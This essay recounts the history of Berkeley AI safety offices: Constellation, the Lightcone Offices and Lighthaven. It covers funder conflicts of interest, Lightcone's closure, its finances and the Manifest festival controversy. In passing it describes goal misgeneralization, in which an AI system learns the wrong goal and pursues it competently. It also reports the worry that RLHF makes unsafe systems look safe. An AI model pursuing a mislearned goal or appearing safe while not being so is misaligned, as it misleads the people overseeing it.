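Many people who have worked in these offices praise them. Jaime Sevilla, who runs the research group Epoch AI, told Constellation that every lunch there sparked rich discussion. Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind recalled learning about ideas at Constellation that later became highly influential. Alex Mallen said that without the Visiting Fellowship he probably would not have moved to Berkeley for good or gotten a job at Redwood, "at least not within the year following". Constellation chose these quotations for its own website, so they don't show how typical such experiences are. Mallen's is the most useful because he describes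 what would probably have happened without the fellowship, though he allows that he might have ended up at Redwood a year or so later.

In another testimonial, someone who used the Lightcone Offices during the summer 2022 MATS program thought that talking to so many researchers there had made them learn more than three times as fast. Thomas Larsen gave almost the same estimate for MATS itself that summer. The program and the office may both have helped, but they can't each have tripled the same person's learning, and the people involved had no way to separate their effects.

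Constellation also points to where its program participants went afterward, including METR, Redwood, the large AI companies, and the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. It doesn't say how many went to each, or how many would have gone anyway. A better measure would be the number of joint projects between tenants who didn't know each other before sharing an office, but nobody seems to have counted them.

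*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the writer's two-week visit to ARC at Constellation. The writer, who had a background in statistical physics, made a point of sitting at different tables and found the conversations open and sometimes surprisingly deep. The other tenants included Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. The office helped the writer meet more people, but the introduction to ARC came through an academic workshop in New York, where the writer had met the physicist who invited them.

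Sharing an office doesn't guarantee that people will explore new ideas together. One researcher compared Constellation with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that closed in 2024. If someone brought a theory about how aliens might build AI to Constellation, the researcher said, people might enjoy discussing it for fifteen minutes over lunch before going back to work. In Oxford, it might have led to three hours at a whiteboard and a draft paper. A regular at Constellation replied that most people there had jobs to do, whereas the Oxford researchers could study whatever they liked. Both saw some value in Constellation's focus. If they are right, a shared office mostly helps people do the jobs they already have.

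Shared offices also have a drawback for people outside them. Researchers who can explain a result over lunch to everyone they want to reach have less reason to write it up. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. According to Transformer, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Critics of Redwood similarly complained that much of its research had never appeared in public. Redwood's researchers could still influence AI companies through people they knew, but someone in another city could not check or build on the unpublished work. This is a serious problem for a field as small as AI safety was in 2022, and supporters of the offices rarely take it into account.

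### A funder in the same office

Some Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation alongside people whose organizations it funded. A comment on the forum page *Criticism thread* explained how this happens without planning. People who care about AI safety move to Berkeley because their colleagues are there. Those who have been around longest tend to run organizations or make grants, and they share offices, friends and parties. Unless they take special care, they may also end up dating each other. The worry is that money then goes to people the grantmakers know, and that others are never considered.

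In 2023 a group posting anonymously as Omega made this case against Redwood. Redwood had received $20 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants, about a third of which went toward Constellation. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was on Redwood's board. The group also reported that another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and that two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with a different grantmaker there. Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood for the desks its own staff used. The group suspected that these ties had helped a young organization with few experienced researchers get so much money.

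The critics also heard from more than ten people, five of them members of Constellation, who felt pressure to conform or defer to others there. Some described having to behave as they thought funders and senior people wanted. When a reader objected that every workplace has some social pressure, the critics conceded that the complaint was fuzzy and made it more specific. Barnes disagreed with them, saying she felt very comfortable at Constellation and had never felt she needed to defer. She also admitted that she was happy to hold her ground and sometimes didn't notice things that bothered other people. At least some people probably did behave differently at lunch with someone who might decide on their next grant.

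Defenders replied that funders often take board seats, and that this is usually a sign of responsible oversight. Familiarity also has practical benefits. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it was much easier to deal with people he already knew. Answering the critics, Thomas said that Karnofsky and another Open Philanthropy employee, Ajeya Cotra, had warned him several times that Redwood was growing too fast, and that he now thought he had been wrong to go ahead. A distant funder might never have noticed the problem, although the warnings didn't stop Redwood from overexpanding.

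One exchange was about researchers without such ties. A defender of Redwood argued that funding it had not left less money for others, because Open Philanthropy had plenty of money and too few people to assess proposals. Jacob Steinhardt, a UC Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, answered that Redwood had also used grantmakers' time, probably more than most grantees because of the board connection. He was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had not funded some academics he considered obvious choices. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that Steinhardt had sent a list of academics in late 2022, when the grantmaker was working full time on applications from people affected by FTX's collapse. The grantmaker had not rejected anyone on the list, but regretted being slow to contact them.

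That explanation is believable, and it makes deliberate favoritism look less likely. It also shows how knowing a funder can matter even when nobody intends it to. The academics needed someone to put their names on a list and a busy grantmaker to find time for it, while Redwood's leaders worked in the same building as their funder. But there is no good evidence about how much money this redirected, or whether the academics would have used it better. The anonymous group promised a fuller critique of Constellation, but Omega's list of posts still didn't include one in May 2024.

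METR has a similar problem with the companies it evaluates, since OpenAI staff were also using Constellation around the time ARC Evals tested GPT-4. METR has never accepted payment from the leading AI companies for its evaluations, but it gets free access to their models and acknowledges that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives."

FAR.AI now has to make these choices as a funder. It uses $12 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to make grants to outside researchers. It has too few people to evaluate open applications, so it considers only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records.

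## The case against the boom: why Lightcone closed its offices and built Lighthaven

Lightcone had also struggled to decide whom to help, and its leaders came to regret many of their choices. On January 26, 2023, Oliver Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told everyone at the Lightcone Offices that the offices would close in March. They explained that they no longer trusted the community they had been supporting.

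### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone opened the offices in August 2021 in rented WeWork rooms and had them running within three weeks. It estimated in *Shutting down the Lightcone Offices* that 500 to 600 people used them, including guests and partygoers. Rent cost about $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000, and contractors $5,000. The total was $110,000 a month, or $1.3 million a year, not counting Lightcone's staff time. The rent was about 50% higher than necessary, partly because Lightcone spent a year looking for a permanent home and often wanted to be able to leave within two months.

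Three groups had their main office there: FAR.AI, AI Impacts and a startup called Encultured. Lightcone had meant to move the offices to the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel it had just bought, but decided to close them instead. Pace first interviewed the leaders of the three groups and 13 other people, and heard about benefits he hadn't known of.

Some of Pace's complaints were about offices in general. He thought that once Lightcone had given people desks, it had little room to experiment with how they worked together. He would rather have met MATS scholars at a four-day workshop and invested in the best than hosted so many for two and a half months. He also thought few new projects had come out of the offices, except between people who already had a long history together. This was only his impression, but it counts against shared offices, since new collaborations are much of their expected benefit.

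### Why Habryka and Pace lost faith

Habryka had justified the offices by assuming that the people in EA and AI safety were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so it was good to help them do more of whatever they were doing. If that assumption was wrong, running the offices well only made things worse. Pace compared Lightcone to a recruiting department that does its job well while the company's chief executive steals money.

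FTX was the obvious reason for doubt. Habryka thought its scale was unusual but that its causes were common. He saw much of the community as somewhat deceptive and too willing to pursue aggressive plans because the expected results looked good. This was his broadest criticism and the hardest to check, and he said he wasn't confident about the details.

Habryka thought the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI had mostly made people want to build it. He also blamed research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Many people counted this work as safety research. He guessed that it had removed an obstacle to selling AI models, attracted a great deal of investment and perhaps started a race between Microsoft and Google. He feared that RLHF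 would also make unsafe systems look safe.

When a reader asked what present-day harm Lightcone could be doing, the reply was that much of the effect of Lightcone's offices had been to get people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Habryka understood Anthropic's plan as building advanced AI to have influence over it, which could work only if the company's leaders were trustworthy. He thought he could judge their character only slightly better than he had judged that of FTX's leaders.

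Pace worried more about the people the money attracted. Many newcomers seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job among nice people, and events had become more about networking. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or trying to work out how to get rewarded. Another person came to the offices looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" but knew little about Yudkowsky and was repeating something a colleague liked to say. Free desks and quick grants would plausibly attract people like this, though the evidence here is anecdotal.

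Pace said Lightcone weighed three things when deciding whom to admit to its offices. The team wanted people whose work it respected, and it kept out people who would drive others away or who had broken important rules. It also admitted people in good standing in EA, such as those with major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and this criterion dominated his decisions in the final year. A grant could therefore help someone get a desk, where they could meet people who might help them get another grant. Habryka felt strong pressure to exclude people who were interesting but a little awkward. He gave in, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

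A reader who did similar work in France asked why Lightcone hadn't simply chosen better people. Pace answered that he had been trying to be a good custodian for all of EA. He had often welcomed people who didn't excite him, such as the first EA member from some country, because he wanted the community to be better connected.

Habryka had many of these doubts before FTX collapsed. In October 2022, while FTX was still paying Lightcone, he wrote a long list of them, covering RLHF, the AI companies, the inner circles that formed around money and status, and the pressure to exclude awkward people. He also wrote that much of his work in recent years might have been bad for the world. The following month, Lightcone still bought a hotel for the same community. He seems to have lived with his doubts until the collapse of FTX made them a reason to stop.

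In the same list, Habryka questioned his own motives. He suspected that he partly just felt alienated because his social world was becoming more professional, and that people in this position often invent fancy reasons for preferring the old ways. He also felt threatened by the growing expectation that anyone in AI safety should have advanced machine learning skills. These feelings are a good reason to discount his complaints about status and atmosphere, but they matter less for his claims about the AI companies, which don't depend on whether he enjoyed the offices.

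### What the critics of the closure said

Habryka had written in October that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the field "seem legit" to outsiders, which he said was different from trying to solve the problem. One commenter guessed that 10% to 20% of the field was doing this. Habryka estimated around 70% of funding and full-time staff, including basically all of DeepMind's work.

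Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought including all of it was "pretty wild." He estimated that about 10% of the effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams went to making the field look legitimate. The figure had been about 20% during a project on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system learns the wrong goal in training and pursues it competently. Habryka was surprised because he thought Shah had once told him that nearly all the teams' work was meant to persuade other people. They concluded that Shah had probably been talking about his collaborators on that project.

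They were also measuring different things. Habryka meant people's motives, while Shah had estimated how they spent their effort. Shah doubted that anyone could measure motives, but guessed that the share was between 10% and 50%. Another commenter pointed out that the answer depends on whom you count, since Habryka included Anthropic's capabilities staff and people with grants to do PhDs. The 70% figure therefore rests mainly on Habryka's considerable experience of reading grant applications.

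Shah also defended persuading other researchers. He thought the real disagreement was about whether experiments on current AI systems teach us anything useful about alignment. He expected Habryka to believe they don't, and if they don't, the researchers' motives hardly matter.

The argument about AI companies depended on how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of people worried about it, which nobody had a good way to calculate. One commenter guessed five years. Another thought cheaper computer chips would have led someone to try the same methods anyway. Even if the community had given AI research a ten-year head start, this commenter expected a world without the community to catch up to within four years of ours, and to care less about safety. Someone who had helped revive LessWrong after a quiet period in 2016 and 2017 wouldn't have given up the site's whole history for five more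 years before powerful AI arrived.

The community's influence on AI company leaders is easier to establish. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, was an early LessWrong user and credits Yudkowsky with getting him to work on powerful AI. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, attended a CFAR workshop in 2015. When Lightcone asked for donations at the end of 2024, it cited LessWrong's influence on these leaders as evidence of the site's importance, though Habryka had called much the same influence a possible disaster two years earlier. He still thought the wider community had done about as much harm as good, and that it was unclear which was larger.

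### The rationalist community

Habryka also believed that EA's aggressive recruiting had displaced much of the rationalist community in the Bay Area. He regretted this both for personal reasons and because he thought the rationalists were better able to think clearly about AI. Many researchers had told him that they thought better after leaving Berkeley or distancing themselves from its social core, though he didn't know whether their work had improved.

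He later blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules, in which people felt they had to hold certain views to seem sensible. He thought the hierarchy became harsher after FTX fell, because there was less money and more projects were at risk.

Influential people also put pressure on LessWrong, asking Habryka to delete posts or act against their authors. The posts covered topics such as whether OpenAI took alignment seriously, whether to use genetic engineering against malaria-carrying mosquitoes, and whether to try to make people more intelligent. None of these people had first argued against the posts in public. Habryka thought that seven years earlier, users would have felt free to discuss most of these topics.

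The person who had helped revive LessWrong remembered those earlier years differently. When the site was nearly dead, they could hardly discuss with anyone whether OpenAI might be bad for the world. New posts on LessWrong rose from 1,303 in 2016 to 4,538 in 2022, so by this measure the community had grown online while Habryka felt it was losing ground in Berkeley. But part of that growth came from interest in AI, and more posts don't necessarily mean more of the old culture.

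### Buying and running Lighthaven

Lightcone still believed in physical spaces. It had paid $16.5 million for the Rose Garden Inn a week before FTX's bankruptcy, and Tallinn's $20 million loan covered the price and about $3.5 million of the renovation. Lightcone spent roughly $6 million on the renovation, including repairs to more water and mold damage than it had expected. It spent another $1.2 million on the property next door. The rest of the money came mostly from SFF and Open Philanthropy.

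The result was Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet. Habryka filled it with indoor and outdoor nooks that comfortably hold no more than about eight people. At most conferences people talk in hallways, where they have to stand and a conversation can easily grow to 20 people. He hoped that visitors would come for a weekend or a few weeks and that the best of them would gradually stay longer.

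Habryka calculated at the end of 2024 that Lighthaven had left Lightcone about $2.5 million worse off than renting the old offices would have. Donors had put about $3 million into the building and it had lost $1.5 million in operation, while the offices would have cost about $2 million over the same period. His calculation assumes the property was worth the $20 million that Lightcone owed on it. He thought a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only about $15 million, which would raise the loss to $7.5 million. He believed the purchase made sense in hindsight, but that nobody would have funded it in advance without the appetite for risk that FTX had created.

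The yearly accounts are simpler. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 plan | 2024 actual | 2025 plan | 2025 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, staff and taxes | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest on the loan | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

In 2024 Lighthaven earned $800,000 more than Lightcone had expected but also cost $800,000 more to run, so it lost as much as Lightcone had planned. In 2025 revenue was again higher than expected, but costs rose by even more. Before interest, the campus made $200,000 in 2024 and $600,000 in 2025, which is respectable for a new conference venue but not enough to pay the interest on the loan. Lightcone postponed its 2024 interest payment, so it had to make two payments in 2025, and it used donations for the late one.

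Lightcone set prices for many groups it already knew by asking each for the most it would pay, estimating what the event would cost Lightcone, and charging the midpoint. On average, the groups valued their events at about twice Lightcone's cost. An event that cost Lightcone $10,000 would be worth $20,000 to the group, which would pay $15,000. Lightcone concluded that Lighthaven was worth about a third more to its customers than they paid. Customers had a reason to understate what they would pay, so the true value could be higher.

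Habryka prefers charging for space because of what happened at the offices. When desks are free, more people want them than can have them, so someone has to choose. People then have an incentive to impress whoever is choosing, and those turned away feel rejected. Someone who had worked at the offices almost from the start made the same argument, thought these status contests had burned out Lightcone's team, and recommended charging for desks even if grants covered most of the price. Habryka now charges whenever he can, although he expects this to prevent some arrangements that would have benefited everyone. Lighthaven has about 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's staff, compared with more than 100 people who had regular access to the offices.

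This argument is persuasive about flattery but less so about dependence on funders. Many AI safety organizations pay for events with grants, so a donor's opinion of them still affects whether they can afford Lighthaven. However, Lightcone no longer has to form an opinion of everyone who walks in.

### The festivals and the Guardian's report

Lighthaven's first large public event was Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Manifold, which runs a prediction market website, hosted it in September 2023 and expected a mix of economists, forecasters, stock traders and researchers who study threats to humanity (Manifold, 2023). About 250 people came, according to Manifold and Manifund's *Manifest 2024* (2024).

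Lightcone ran a festival, LessOnline, on the weekend of May 31, 2024. In *some thoughts on LessOnline*, one of the organizers called it a family reunion for the blogs that LessWrong grew out of. Lightcone gave free invitations to more than 100 writers, most of whom came, and sold over 300 tickets. Half the attendees lived outside California. They rated it 8.7 out of 10 on average, and 75% said they would come again, according to *LessOnline 2025 early bird tickets on sale* (2025). Some found it crowded or had trouble starting conversations. LessOnline only just broke even in 2024, but the next year more than 600 people came and it made a small profit.

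In *Reflections on Less Online*, a newcomer who had crossed the country for LessOnline gave a warmer picture of the community than Habryka had. While looking for breakfast, the newcomer met five people who invited them to play Zendo, a logic game. The newcomer didn't much care about Zendo, but was delighted to find five people who thought such a game was worth playing. This account is weak evidence about those who had drifted away from the community, because people who pay to travel to a festival are likely to enjoy it, but it does suggest that the old culture could still attract new people.

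Manifest returned to Lighthaven on June 7, 2024, this time hosted by Manifold and Manifund, a grantmaking charity. On June 16, The Guardian linked the campus to FTX's money and described several of the festival's speakers as promoters of eugenics or scientific racism.

The report wrongly called Manifund a prediction market. Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024) listed four more errors that Habryka alleged. He denied that FTX's money had bought Lighthaven, said the report had misidentified the owner and legal agent of the company that held the property, and said he had never received the reporters' email. None of these points concerned the speakers.

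In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), a pseudonymous attendee called the report flawed but agreed with its main claim. The attendee counted eight special guests at LessOnline and Manifest whom they associated with eugenics or claims about racial differences in intelligence. They thought these guests had attracted others who came mainly for those subjects and tested strangers with coded remarks. But the attendee also found people extremely friendly, had a good time overall and would probably go again. They didn't live in the Bay Area and couldn't say how typical the events were of rationalists there.

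Austin Chen, one of Manifest's organizers, took responsibility for inviting about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests. In *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?* (2024), he replied that most of them were not controversial and that he had invited the others for specific reasons. Richard Hanania, a political writer and the most controversial guest, had run a forecasting competition with Manifold and defended prediction markets to regulators. Chen found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful" but cared more about whether speakers had something to add than about their worst opinions. He also hoped that meeting in person would remind opponents that the other side was human.

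Chen conceded part of the criticism. A couple of months before the festival, the organizers had worried that too many controversial guests would drive reasonable people away. They tried to balance this by inviting people who were "warm, kind and gracious," and he thought they could have done more. He added that Manifest was mostly not an EA event. He guessed that 15% to 25% of attendees identified with EA, and said that ticket sales and corporate sponsors had paid for everything.

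The replies to Chen showed that the worry was justified. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, the kind of person Manifest wanted, stayed away because of some of the guests. A Black attendee had almost stayed away for the same reason. They walked past a conversation in which someone asked Hanania why Black people did so poorly in so many areas, and said this "did not feel great." They still enjoyed the festival, and some of the controversial people were very kind to them, but they thought many others would reasonably have felt unwelcome.

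Others in the discussion argued that asking organizers to drop a speaker is a way of controlling what everyone else can hear. The concern is fair, but organizers choose speakers anyway, and inviting one person can keep another away. Habryka had regretted excluding awkward people from the offices to please everyone else. Manifest's organizers made nearly the opposite choice and also lost people.

The Curve, a conference about the future of AI held in Berkeley that November, went back to choosing most of its guests. It planned to invite about 150 people who disagreed with one another, including staff of leading AI companies, safety researchers, policy analysts and advocates of both slower and faster development, according to The Curve's *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* reported that they were meant to discuss whether AI threatens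 humanity's survival, whether companies should release their models for anyone to download, and when governments should regulate. Manifund and another nonprofit, the Golden Gate Institute for AI, hosted the next Curve at Lighthaven in October 2025, according to Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025).
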